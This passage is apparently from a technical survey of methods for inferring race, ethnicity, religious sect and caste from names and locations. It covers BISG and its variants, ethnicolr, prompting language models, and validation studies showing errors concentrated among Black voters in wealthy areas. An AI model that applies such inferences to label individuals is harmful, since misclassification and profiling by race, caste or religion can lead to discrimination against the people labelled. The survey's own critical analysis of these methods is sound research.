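Ioan Voicu (2018) extended the formula to include first names. In Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), with f standing for the first name,

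P(r | f, s, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(f | r′) × P(g | r′)]

The new term, P(f | r), is the share of people in group r who have that first name. Suppose the Lee in the mostly white neighbourhood has a first name held by 4 in every 1,000 Asian Americans and 1 in every 1,000 people in each other group. Her Asian total rises from 21.6 to 86.4 relative to the other groups' totals, and her chance of being Asian rises from 27% to 60%.

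First names can help distinguish Black from white Americans who share a surname, and they also help when marriage has changed a surname. For years, it was hard to find a table of first names by race and ethnicity. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provides one based on mortgage applications, but it covers only 4,250 names, and mortgage applicants are not a random sample of the population. The Census Bureau's 2020 name tables now cover far more names.

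BIFSG needs a stronger independence assumption than BISG because it also requires first names to be unrelated to surnames and addresses within each race. But an Asian American whose first name is Minh is much more likely to have the surname Nguyen than Lee, because both Minh and Nguyen are Vietnamese. BIFSG treats the two names as separate evidence even though they partly overlap, so its probabilities can be too close to 0% or 100%.

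Analysts can add other characteristics in the same way. Decter-Frain notes that researchers have used characteristics such as age, gender and party affiliation with voter files, and he adds middle names in his own test. Each characteristic requires a table of how common it is within each race and adds another independence assumption.

### Larger name dictionaries

*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) uses the six Southern states' voter files to cover more of the surnames missing from the census table. Its dictionaries cover 338,000 surnames, about twice as many as the census table, along with 136,000 first names and 125,000 middle names. In its tests, adding the new names cut the share of voters whom BISG misclassified from 16.7% to 13.2%.

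Some of these entries rest on very few people. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven voter files from each state, so someone who stayed registered from 2018 to 2021 counts seven times. They kept any name that appeared at least 25 times, so a name may come from only four people. About 40% of the surnames appear between 25 and 49 times. If three of the four people with a name are Asian, the dictionary lists it as 75% Asian, but one more voter could change that figure considerably.

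The six states also differ from the rest of the country. Only 1.6% of the voters in the files are Asian, and 7.9% are Hispanic. An analyst elsewhere can use the dictionaries in either of two ways, and each requires an assumption:

- If she takes P(race | name) from them, people with a given name must have the same racial makeup in the South as elsewhere.
- If she takes P(name | race), members of a given race must have the same mix of names in the South as elsewhere.

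In either case, registered voters must also resemble people who are not registered.

The Lee example suggests that P(name | race) is safer to use than P(race | name). Most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black, while Asian people are the largest group among Lees nationally, so a name's racial makeup varies by region. The mix of names within a race varies too, but BISG already assumes that it does not. Rosenman and colleagues compared their surname figures with the 2010 census table and found correlations of at least 0.95 for P(race | surname) in the four main groups. They could check only surnames common enough to appear in the census table, but the dictionaries matter most for surnames that are missing from it.

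### Fully Bayesian BISG: when the census counted nobody

If the census counted no Asian residents on a block, P(g | Asian) is zero, and BISG gives everyone on that block a zero chance of being Asian, even a woman named Nguyen. The count can be zero because her family moved in after the census, because the census missed them, or because of the noise added for privacy. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that the census often undercounts minority groups, so these errors affect some groups more than others.

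*Addressing Census Data Problems in Race Imputation* (Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, 2022) addressed this with fully Bayesian BISG. Standard BISG takes census counts as exact, while the fully Bayesian version treats a block's true racial makeup as unknown and the census count as imperfect evidence about it. It describes the uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible sets of racial shares that add up to 100%.

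In its simplest form, this amounts to adding a small number, α, to every group's count. If the census counted N(r, g) people of race r among the N(g) residents of place g, and there are K groups, the expected share of group r is

[N(r, g) + α] ÷ [N(g) + K × α]

On a block where the census counted 95 white residents, 5 Black residents and nobody else, setting α = 1 adds one person to each of the five groups from the Lee example and raises the Asian share from zero to 1 in 105. A Lee on this block has about a 10% chance of being Asian, and someone with a more distinctively Asian surname would have a much higher chance. On a block with thousands of residents, adding one person to each group would barely change the shares.

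The method also learns from the other people in the file. A computer first gives everyone a provisional race. It then goes through them one at a time and redraws each person's race at random, with probabilities proportional to

P(s | r) × [N(r, g) + n(r, g) + α]

Here n(r, g) is the number of *other* people in the file who live in the same place and whose provisional race is r. The computer repeats the draws many times, and a person's probability of belonging to each group is the share of draws that put her in it. If several people named Nguyen and Kim have moved to a block since the census, most draws will classify them as Asian. This raises the block's estimated Asian share, and with it the estimated probability that someone named Lee who lives there is Asian.

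Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution to combine census counts with a local sample of people whose race is known. They multiply the census counts by a weight between 0 and 1 and add the counts from the sample. Suppose the census found 5 white, 3 Black and 2 Hispanic residents, and the sample contains 2 white people, 3 Black people and 1 Hispanic person. With a weight of 0.25, the totals are 3.25, 3.75 and 1.5, so the estimated Black share is 44%, compared with 30% in the census and 50% in the sample. The researchers make these estimates separately for people with different outcomes, such as those who received a loan and those who did not.

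Both methods correct the figures for places. They still assume that surnames are independent of place within each race.

### Raking: matching known totals

Greengard and Gelman added the number of people with each surname in each place, which BISG ignores. State voter files provide these counts even where they do not record race. For example, an analyst in New York can count the voters named Kim in every county and take the racial makeup of the state's registered voters from the Current Population Survey, a federal household survey.

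They combine these figures through raking, a standard procedure for adjusting a table until its totals match known ones. It has four steps:

1. Use BISG to estimate how many voters of each race there are for every surname in every county.
2. Add up the estimates for each race across the state, and scale them to match the survey.
3. Rescale the estimates for each surname in each county so that they add up to the actual number of voters there with that name.
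4. Repeat the second and third steps until both sets of totals match.

Suppose a county has ten voters named Kim, and BISG estimates that six are Asian and four are white. If BISG's statewide total is 20% below the survey figure for Asian voters and 2% above it for white voters, the second step multiplies the six by 1.25 and the four by 0.98. The results, 7.5 and 3.9, add up to more than ten, so the third step scales them down to about 6.6 and 3.4. That changes the statewide totals again, so the procedure repeats.

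In symbols, the final estimate of the number of people with surname s, place g and race r is

m(s, g, r) = A(g, r) × B(s, r) × C(s, g) × exp(θ(r) + θ(s, g))

A and B are the usual census tables of race by place and race by surname, and C is the voter file's count of surnames by place. The procedure chooses the θ terms so that the totals match. Of the estimates that match, raking finds the one closest to BISG's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. In tests on Florida's 2020 voters, raking cut the average error in estimates of county racial makeup from 10% to 4%.

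Raking does not assume that surname and place are independent within a race, but its correction is limited. For a given surname and place, C(s, g) and θ(s, g) are the same for every race, so they cancel when an analyst calculates a person's race probabilities. This leaves the BISG estimate multiplied by one statewide factor for each race. If the factors raise the odds that a Lee in a Korean district is Asian rather than white by 30%, they do the same for a Lee in a Vietnamese district. Raking can therefore correct a state's totals, but it does not account for differences in where particular Asian surnames are concentrated.

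The result also depends on the accuracy of the totals. The survey's figures for registered voters differ from those in the voter files, noticeably in North Carolina, partly because of sampling error and people who do not answer. Outside elections, the totals may not exist. A car lender can count its customers by surname and county, but it usually has no survey of their race.

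## Ethnicolr, its successors and language models

The census table leaves out roughly a tenth of Americans because their surnames are too rare. But someone who has never seen the surname Hernandes would still guess that it is Hispanic, because it looks like Hernandez. A computer model can make similar guesses after training on a file that records both names and race. It might learn, to use two examples from Chasalow and colleagues, that surnames ending in "dez" are often Hispanic and that names starting with "zh" are more likely to be Chinese.

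The best-known model of this kind is ethnicolr, a free software package that Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018) introduced in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*. Other papers cite the same work as Chintalapati, Laohaprapanon and Sood. When only a surname is available and it is a common one such as Smith, the census percentages are already the best estimate, so spelling adds nothing. Spelling models help with unlisted or misspelled surnames, and they help most with full names, which the census tables do not cover.

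### How ethnicolr works

Sood and Laohaprapanon trained their main models on Florida's 2017 voter file, which lists about 13 million people with their self-reported race. They dropped Native American and multiracial voters because there were so few, leaving four groups: white (67%), Hispanic (17%), Black (14%) and Asian (2%).

The program cuts each name into overlapping pairs of letters, so Smith becomes Sm, mi, it and th. It ignores pairs that are very rare or that appear in more than 30% of names, which leaves 1,146 pairs for surnames and 1,604 for full names. It represents each pair as a list of 32 numbers, which training adjusts.

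A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processes the pairs in order. After each pair, it updates a set of numbers that represents the name so far, using adjustable "gates" to control how much of the earlier information it keeps. The effect of "ez" can therefore depend on the letters before it. After the last pair, a final layer converts these numbers into a probability for each group.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its average log loss, which for each voter is

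−log P(the voter's actual race | name)

If the model gives a Black voter a 50% chance of being Black, the loss is 0.69, and if it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the racial makeup of people with similar names in the training data.

The full-name model processes surname and first name as one sequence. It can learn that certain first names and surnames go together, so it does not need BIFSG's assumption that the two are unrelated within each race. Sood and Laohaprapanon tested both models on 197,562 Florida voters kept out of the training data.

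| | Surname only: precision | Surname only: recall | Full name: precision | Full name: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 95% | 86% | 95% |
| Black | 64% | 21% | 73% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| Asian | 77% | 41% | 77% | 49% |
| Average, weighted by group size | 79% | 81% | 83% | 84% |

Adding first names doubled recall for Black voters, but the full-name model still missed 57% of them. The averages look better because most of the test voters were white. Labelling everyone white would have been right 74% of the time, compared with 84% for the full-name model.

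Sood and Laohaprapanon also trained models on more than 130,000 names from Wikipedia, sorted into 13 categories that mix race, region and religion, such as "Japanese", "Jewish" and "Nordic". Given a full name, the model identified 89% of the Japanese names but only 43% of the Jewish ones and 41% of the Germanic ones. The Wikipedia names are mostly those of famous people, and each appears only once, so the data contain no information on how common a name is in any population.

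The choice of model can change a study's findings. Sood and Laohaprapanon estimated that Black donors gave 10.2% of the money in US campaign-finance records for 2010 when they used census surname data, and 7.9% when they used the Florida full-name model. The donors' race is not on record, so neither estimate can be checked.

### How the package has changed

The developers have since added more models, whose estimates for the same name can differ sharply. The package's documentation, appeler's *ethnicolr*, shows the results for the surname Sawyer. A Florida model with four groups gives a Sawyer a 79% chance of being white. A Florida model that adds an "other" group gives a 38% chance of being white, 25% of being "other" and 10% of being Asian, although only 2% of Florida voters are Asian. One likely explanation is that the developers trained the second model on a sample with similar numbers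 from each group, which makes small groups seem more common than they are.

The package also reports an uncertainty range for each estimate, 71–86% for the first model and 30–45% for the second. The ranges do not overlap, because each covers only the variation within one model. A user relying on either range would not know that a different training sample could halve the estimate.

A second package, ethnicolr2, followed in August 2023. According to Ecosyste.ms' software index entry, *ethnicolr2*, it includes models trained on unique names. Counting each name once keeps common names such as Smith and Garcia from dominating the training, which should help with rare names, but the model no longer learns how many people have each name.

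The developers report on their page *Ethnicolr model artifacts* that the current Florida full-name model chooses the right group 68% of the time. This score is not comparable with the 84% reported in 2018, because the new model has five groups and the developers tested it differently. They also found that some older models had been trained and tested on overlapping records, which tends to inflate scores, but do not say which.

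The newest version can return a set of possible groups instead of a single label, and it gives no estimate for names in scripts it does not support. Its developers warn users not to base decisions about individuals on the results, including decisions about jobs, credit and health care.

### Why a model misjudges a new population

A model trained on Florida voters learns the racial makeup of Florida voters with each kind of name. Suppose it gives a certain name a 20% chance of being Asian and an 80% chance of being white, and a lender applies it to customers who are 20% Asian and 50% white. If each group has the same mix of names in both populations, the correct probability for group r is proportional to

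P(r | name) in Florida × (r's share of the lender's customers ÷ r's share of Florida voters)

For Asian customers this gives 0.2 × 20 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 2.1, and for white customers 0.8 × 50 ÷ 67 ≈ 0.6. A customer with this name therefore has a 78% chance of being Asian, although the Florida model would label her white. BISG makes this kind of adjustment for every neighbourhood, but ethnicolr does not use addresses.

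The correction fails if the names within each group also differ between populations. A model that has learned mostly Cuban surnames from Florida's Hispanic voters may do worse with Mexican surnames in California. Sood and Laohaprapanon raised this concern themselves, and added that Black and Hispanic people are especially likely to be missing from voter files. If unregistered people have different names from registered ones, the model's scores on voters overstate how well it works on the whole population.

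An organisation with some self-reported race data can at least test a model on its own population. SCAN Health Plan in California had race data for about 47% of its members, and ethnicolr's surname model labelled 83% of them correctly, according to appeler. The plan then applied the model to the rest, whose names may differ from those of the members who reported their race.

### Other trained classifiers

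Several later tools keep ethnicolr's approach but change the network or the training data. The R package rethnicity uses an LSTM to process names in both directions (Xie 2021, *Rethnicity*). It also rebalances its training data so that the model finds more members of minority groups (Dasanaike 2026, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*).

Rebalancing raises recall but worsens calibration. In Xie's example, a person named Samuel Jackson gets an 89% chance of being Black. If the training sample had equal numbers from all four groups, adjusting that figure to the racial makeup of Florida's voters would lower it to about 68%.

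*raceBERT* (Parasurama, 2021) replaced the LSTM with a transformer, which compares all parts of a name with one another instead of processing them in order. Trained on Florida voters, the model reached an average F1 score of 0.86, a 4.1% improvement on the previous best, with gains of 15–17% for non-white names. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

In *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, Li (2023) avoided relying on a single state by training on voter data from all 50, and reported F1 scores up to 36.8% higher than earlier machine-learning models. But most states do not ask voters their race, so many of the race labels must come from another source.

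NamePrism differs more from ethnicolr. Its developers used 74 million names from email and social media, each paired with a nationality, to sort people into 39 nationality groups. It represents names as lists of numbers learned from people's contacts. Because people tend to write to others of similar background, names that often occur together in contact data get similar numbers, even if their spellings differ completely. NamePrism can also estimate the six US census categories. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021), a study of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, used these estimates and classed programmers as "Unknown" if no group's probability exceeded 80%.

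Zest Race Predictor, from the lending-software company Zest AI, uses decision trees to combine a person's full name with census data about their neighbourhood. BIFSG uses the same kinds of information, but Zest's model learns how to combine them from voter files instead of using Bayes' rule.

### Asking a language model

All these classifiers need training data that link names to race or nationality, and many countries lack such data. Large language models were already trained on books, news and other text in which names appear alongside ethnic and religious descriptions. Dasanaike tested whether such a model could classify a person from a name and a location by choosing from a list of groups.

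The main test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with 2,500 from each of four racial groups in each state. Dasanaike tried six language models, varied the information in the prompt, and compared the results with BISG based on surname and county. The table shows the share of voters that BISG and two of the models each labelled correctly.

| Information used | Gemini 3 Flash, Florida | GPT-4o, Florida | BISG, Florida | Gemini 3 Flash, N. Carolina | GPT-4o, N. Carolina | BISG, N. Carolina |
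|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8% | 78.5% | – | 83.5% | 80.5% | – |
| Full name | 82.8% | 78.2% | – | 82.3% | 79.6% | – |
| Surname and county | 76.0% | 69.9% | 68.2% | 74.3% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| Surname | 69.7% | 64.7% | – | 68.3% | 64.5% | – |

With full names, Gemini beat BISG by 15.6 percentage points in Florida. Half of that gain came from first and middle names, which this version of BISG did not use. In North Carolina, those names accounted for almost two-thirds of the gain. When both methods had only surname and county, Gemini was the only model that clearly beat BISG. GPT-4o barely beat it, and the other four models did worse in both states.

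First names help most in identifying Black voters. Gemini with full names identified 82% of Florida's Black voters, compared with 49% for BISG. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini also identified only 49%, even with full names.

Dasanaike's abstract compares a best score of 84.7% with BISG's 68.2%, but the two figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from tests on only 300 Florida voters. BISG scored 79.8% in one of those tests, which narrows the gap from 16.5 points to 4.9. BISG's higher score on the small sample is unlikely to be due to chance, and the sample probably had a different racial mix.

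The balanced samples also put BISG at a disadvantage. Its estimates start from actual population shares, so it leans towards "white" for ambiguous names. That usually helps, but not in a sample where only a quarter are white. Dasanaike also tested 1,000 local elected officials from a dataset that is about 65% white. With name and city, Gemini labelled 90.4% correctly, compared with 84.5% for BISG. Without the city, Gemini scored 81.4%, about the same as a surname-only method (81.9%). Local officials appear in news stories, so a model given a name and a city might recognise some of them.

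Small changes to the prompt also affect accuracy. In tests on 300 Florida voters, accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% across six wordings. Adding the voter's party raised it from 84.7% to 86.7%, a difference of only six people. Using party would also be a poor choice in a study of race and voting, because the estimated race would depend partly on the political behaviour under study.

### Lebanese sects and Indian castes

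Language models can sort names into categories that have no official name table. Lebanon's voter file records each person's religious sect, and Dasanaike gave the models 3,500 names from it, 500 from each of seven sects. Gemini labelled 64.3% correctly, compared with 14.3% expected from random guessing. It correctly labelled 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive surnames, and 86% of Shia voters. It did worse than random guessing on Roman Catholics, labelling only 12% correctly, probably because Roman Catholics share many names with other Christians.

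India reserves some seats in parliament for members of the Scheduled Castes, which are historically disadvantaged Dalit communities, and others for members of the Scheduled Tribes, which are indigenous communities. Gemini correctly sorted 129 of 130 members from reserved seats into the two groups using only their names. But these are national politicians whose seats are public knowledge, so the model may have recognised them instead of inferring their group from their names.

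Two other Indian tests are more informative because the people in them are less well known. Both used four official caste categories, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemini scored 74% on landowners in Bihar and 57% on village council heads in Rajasthan. Many surnames in Bihar, such as Paswan, identify a caste, and Gemini correctly classified 97% of the Scheduled Caste landowners there. In Rajasthan, where names indicate caste less consistently, it correctly classified 48% of the Scheduled Caste council heads.

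With Dasanaike's prompts, a language model returns a label rather than a probability. The results are also hard to reproduce, because a company can change or withdraw its model. To avoid depending on a company's service, Dasanaike used Gemini's labels for 1,200 Florida voters to train a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary computer. The small model labelled 79.7% of 300 test voters correctly, compared with 76.2% for BISG.

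### eBISG: estimates for unlisted surnames

Dasanaike and Imai kept BISG and used a language model only to fill the gaps in its surname table. Their method, embedding-powered BISG (eBISG), uses text embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Their embedding model represents each name with 1,024 numbers.

A neural network trained on the 2020 census surname table predicts a surname's racial breakdown from its embedding, so it can also estimate a breakdown for surnames that are not in the table. BISG uses this estimate in place of the national racial makeup, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. A second version adds a similar network for first names.

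A third version uses the embedding of the full name, including any middle name. Dasanaike and Imai trained it on two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. They tested all the versions on voters in Florida and North Carolina. For each census tract, they compared the average probability for a group with its true share of voters. The table shows the average error in percentage points for voters with unlisted surnames.

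| | Standard BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, North Carolina | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Asian, North Carolina | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Black, Florida | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Asian, Florida | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The full-name version cut the error for Hispanic voters by 75% in North Carolina but only 34% in Florida. Dasanaike and Imai attribute the weaker result to Florida's much larger Hispanic population, which is unlike those of the four training states. The surname version is trained on national census data, so it avoids this problem, but its gains are smaller.

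The improvement across all voters is modest because only about 12% have unlisted surnames. In North Carolina, for example, the full-name version reduced the error for Hispanic voters from 4.5 to 4.0 points.

Dasanaike and Imai also suggest that unlisted surnames are much of the reason BISG makes more mistakes about Black people in richer areas. In North Carolina, Dasanaike found that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest. Gemini's errors showed no statistically significant trend with income. But only about 8% of the Black voters in Dasanaike and Imai's samples have unlisted surnames, which is too few to explain most of a 25-point increase among all Black voters.

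### lBISG: probabilities from short lists

Where no table of names by race exists, eBISG has nothing to learn from. List-powered BISG (lBISG), which Chasalow and colleagues released in November 2026, needs only a list of typical names for each group and the racial makeup of each place. For Florida, it works as follows:

1. Gemini writes lists of surnames for four racial groups. The researchers prompt it separately for different national origins, such as Korean and Japanese, and keep the 1,000 surnames per group that it returns most often.
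2. A neural network uses embeddings to score every surname in the voter file by how likely it is to be on each list.
3. A computer sorts the surnames into clusters with similar scores. There are 7,500 clusters for Florida.
4. A set of equations estimates how common each cluster is within each race, based on where people with those surnames live.
5. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with the racial makeup of a person's census block.

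The scores from the second step are not race probabilities. Lee, for example, gets too high an Asian score for Florida because Gemini put it on the Asian list. The fourth step uses geography to correct such errors.

For a cluster of names b, a place g and a race r, the equation is

P(b | g) = Σ [P(b | r) × P(r | g)]

The left side is the share of people in the place who have a name in the cluster, which an analyst can count. P(r | g) is the place's racial makeup, which comes from the census. The only unknown is P(b | r), the share of each race with a name in the cluster.

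Suppose there are two groups, Asian and other, and two towns. The first town is 10% Asian, and 4.8% of its residents have names in the cluster. The second is 50% Asian, and 20% of its residents do. If x is the share of Asian people with such names and y is the share of everyone else, then

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.048

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.20

The analyst can find the solution, x = 0.39 and y = 0.01, without knowing any individual's race. In the first town, 4.8% of residents have a name in the cluster and 3.9% are Asian and have such a name, so a person with one of these names has an 81% chance of being Asian. In the second town the chance is 98%.

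The towns must differ in racial makeup. If both were 10% Asian, the two equations would have the same left side and could not separate x from y. With more groups, the method needs at least as many places as groups. In practice there are thousands of places, and no solution fits them all exactly, so lBISG uses weighted least squares:

φ = (MᵀWM)⁻¹MᵀWρ

ρ lists the cluster's share of residents in each place, M is the table of racial makeup by place, and W gives more weight to places with more people. The result, φ, is the estimated share of each race's members who have a name in the cluster.

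This approach assumes that, within each race, the share of people with names in a given cluster is the same everywhere. This is weaker than BISG's assumption about individual surnames. If Mexican and Cuban surnames fall into the same cluster, one county can have more Mexican surnames and another more Cuban ones without violating the assumption. But if Korean and Chinese surnames fall into separate clusters, a Korean district violates the assumption, just as it violates BISG's.

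### How well lBISG works

A poor list usually makes lBISG less informative but does not by itself bias the results, because the equations allow for wrong labels. In Florida, only 17% of the voters with a surname on Gemini's Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list based on the census table. Even so, lBISG was clearly better than using addresses alone for every group. It nearly matched standard BISG for white voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but did worse for Black voters and worse still for Asian voters.

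Chasalow and colleagues also tested their method on a harder problem, in which the census publishes the number of Asian residents in each county but not how many are Chinese or Japanese. They used all 75.8 million records from the 1900 census, which identify both groups. This version requires that almost nobody outside a group has a name on its list. The share of a county's residents with listed Chinese surnames is then the county's Chinese share multiplied by the fraction of Chinese people the list covers. The method finds the coverage rates for the Chinese and Japanese lists that best reproduce the known Asian totals across counties.

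The Chinese list included names such as Law and Hay, which many white Americans also had, and 81% of the people with a listed surname were not Asian. But these non-Asian people made up only 0.4% of the non-Asian population, so the assumption held well enough. The estimated Chinese and Japanese shares of each county correlated at 0.96 with the true shares. However, the highest individual probabilities were too high. Of the people given about a 97% chance of being Japanese, 73% were.

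Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, so Chasalow and colleagues calculated each town's religious makeup from the same voter file they used to test lBISG. A researcher whose data didn't record sect would not have those figures. With these figures, lBISG was well calibrated for the Maronites, Shia, Sunni and Druze, but overconfident for three smaller Christian sects. Of the voters given about a 98% chance of being Armenian Orthodox, 75% were. Most of the rest were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because the surnames identify Armenians but not their denomination.

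Chasalow and colleagues also asked a language model directly for the probability of each group given a surname. lBISG's probabilities led to more accurate estimates of group averages than these direct answers for most groups, and they were better calibrated in the 1900 census and for most Lebanese sects.

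## How well the inferences match self-reported race

An auditor may want a proxy to give the right label for each person, well-calibrated race probabilities, or an accurate total for each group. A proxy can match self-reported race well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, 300 of them Black, and a proxy gives every borrower a 30% chance of being Black. The probabilities are well calibrated and add up to the correct total of 300. But the most likely label for every borrower is "not Black", so the labels miss all 300 Black borrowers. Another proxy that correctly labels 200 of the Black borrowers and wrongly labels 100 other borrowers as Black also gives a total of 300, even though a third of the people it labels Black are not.

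### Tests on health-plan members and voters

When Elliott and colleagues added the census surname table to BISG in 2009, they compared the new estimates with the self-reported race of 1,921,133 members of a national health plan and found a high correlation. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race*, a study of credit records, reports concordance statistics for BISG of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian people and Pacific Islanders, and 0.93 for both white and Black people.

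A concordance statistic measures how well a method ranks people. A value of 0.95 means that if an analyst picks one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic person at random, the Hispanic person has the higher Hispanic probability 95% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Because the statistic depends only on ranking, it doesn't measure calibration or the accuracy of estimated totals. For example, halving everyone's Hispanic probability would halve the estimated number of Hispanic people but leave the statistic unchanged.

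Adjaye‐Gbewonyo, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding Method (BISG)*, tested labels instead. They assigned 191,494 members of Kaiser Permanente Georgia, a managed-care organisation, who had reported their race, to groups using a range of probability cutoffs above 50%. They measured precision and recall at each cutoff and checked whether the results varied by gender and age.

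Decter-Frain examined labels, calibration and totals together, using about 26 million voters in Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and California. He trained several machine-learning models on voters from three states and tested them on the fourth. BISG and the models used the same figures for names and census blocks, so any difference in their results came from how they combined those figures.

With only surname and block, neither BISG nor the models were consistently better at ranking individuals. When Decter-Frain added first and middle names, the models beat BISG in every state. They scored about the same as one another, so a simple regression was enough to get most of the gain. Regression probably beat BISG because it estimates how much weight to give each name, while BISG treats every name as independent evidence.

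The models were also at least as well calibrated as BISG in most cases. Asian voters in California were an exception. Both approaches underestimated the probability that these voters were Asian, but the models did worse, probably because they were trained on data from states with few Asian voters.

The models estimated the racial makeup of census tracts better in Georgia and North Carolina, while the results in Florida and California were mixed. BISG estimated the white share of tracts well in Florida, the site of an influential earlier validation, but overestimated it in the other three states. It underestimated the Black share in the three Southern states and overestimated it in California, so correcting California's estimates of the Black share for the error found in the South would make them worse.

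Both approaches did badly on people whose race was "other", scoring mostly 0.5 to 0.7. Decter-Frain says researchers usually tolerate this because the group is less than 1% of the population, but in his data the group's share ranged from 2.3% of voters in Florida to 11.5% in California.

### Right and wrong labels in North Carolina

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used BIFSG to assign the most likely race to each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who lived in the 100 ZIP codes with the most registered voters. They published a full count of right and wrong labels. The table below rearranges their counts and adds the recall, precision and count errors calculated from them.

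| Self-reported race | Labelled Asian | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled other | Labelled white | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 17,907 | 1,836 | 1,087 | 4,089 | 6,533 | 31,452 | 57% |
| Black | 448 | 280,480 | 2,765 | 10,060 | 140,072 | 433,825 | 65% |
| Hispanic | 380 | 3,983 | 74,506 | 2,496 | 12,409 | 93,774 | 79% |
| Other | 6,298 | 11,346 | 6,997 | 7,327 | 22,671 | 54,639 | 13% |
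| White | 1,815 | 82,036 | 15,313 | 12,737 | 1,126,267 | 1,238,168 | 91% |
| All voters with the label | 26,848 | 379,681 | 100,668 | 36,709 | 1,307,952 | 1,851,858 | |
| Precision | 67% | 74% | 74% | 20% | 86% | | |
| Error in the group's count | −15% | −12% | +7% | −33% | +6% | | |

Of the 433,825 voters who said they were Black, BIFSG labelled 280,480 Black, a recall of 65%. It labelled another 140,072, nearly a third, white. Of the 379,681 voters it labelled Black, 74% said they were Black.

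Xin and colleagues list precision under the heading "accuracy" and write that BIFSG classified Black voters with an accuracy of 73.9%. Readers could easily mistake this for the share of Black voters that BIFSG identified, which was less than two-thirds. Xin and colleagues also describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but in their table the number of Black voters labelled white is 1.7 times the number of white voters labelled Black.

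Errors in the total counts are smaller than errors about individuals because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. BIFSG missed 153,345 Black voters but added 99,201 people who were not Black, so its count of Black voters was only 12% too low. For Hispanic voters, it missed 19,268 and wrongly added 26,162. Its count was within 7% of the true number despite these more than 45,000 mistakes.

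### Accuracy depends on the racial mix

BIFSG labelled 81% of all these voters correctly. Labelling everyone white would have been right for 67%, the white share of the sample. The overall score mostly measures how well the method does on white people.

The same method can therefore get very different scores in different places. Suppose recall for each group stayed as it was in North Carolina:

- In a sample with equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people, BIFSG would be right 73% of the time.
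- In a town that is 95% white and 5% Black, it would be right about 90% of the time, which sounds better but is worse than labelling everyone white.

In practice, recall varies with local racial makeup because BISG and BIFSG use it to infer race. In a mostly white town, they would correctly identify a larger share of white residents and a smaller share of Black residents. Overall accuracy would rise, but the labels would be less useful for finding Black residents. A validation study is much easier to apply elsewhere if it reports recall and precision for each group and the sample's racial mix.

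### Black people in wealthy neighbourhoods

Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, found that BISG using surname, census tract and party mislabelled about 15% of voters in both Florida and North Carolina. In each state, it mislabelled 7% of white voters but about a third of Black voters. It mislabelled 48% of Asian voters in Florida and 34% in North Carolina.

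Argyle and Barber then compared the errors in predictions based on surname and tract alone with the median income of each voter's tract. Nearly 50% of Black voters were mislabeled in tracts where the median income was between $50,000 and $60,000, and nearly 100% were in the wealthiest tracts. White voters were instead mislabeled most often in the poorest tracts. The correlation with income was weaker for Hispanic voters, and there was no simple trend for Asian voters.

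This happens because Black and white Americans share surnames. Suppose two Black sisters have a surname whose holders are 40% Black and 60% white. One sister lives in a tract that is 60% Black and 40% white, and BISG gives her about an 83% chance of being Black. The other lives in a tract that is 5% Black and 95% white, and BISG gives her about a 15% chance and labels her white. Argyle and Barber call people like the second sister "local minorities". Wealthy tracts are often mostly white, so many of their Black residents are in her position.

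The second sister's 15% may still be well calibrated, so an error rate near 100% does not alone show that the probabilities are wrong. Separate evidence suggests they are somewhat off, since Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG overestimates the white share in wealthy tracts.

The people BISG labels Black are not representative of those who say they are Black. In North Carolina, voters who said they were Black lived in tracts with a median income of $48,435, compared with $41,193 for those BISG labelled Black. Of the self-reported Black voters, 58% lived in a tract where another group was the largest, but only 33% of those BISG labelled Black did.

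Argyle and Barber reduced the problem by feeding BISG's probabilities, along with facts about each voter and neighbourhood, into a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They also gave errors on small groups more weight during training. A model trained in Florida cut the share of Black voters missed in North Carolina from 34% to 27%, and in tracts with median incomes of $80,000 to $100,000 it cut the error rate by nearly half. But it mislabelled 8.3% of white voters, up from 6.9%. The model also uses party and campaign donations, which makes it a poor choice for studies of political behaviour.

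### Other groups that often get the wrong label

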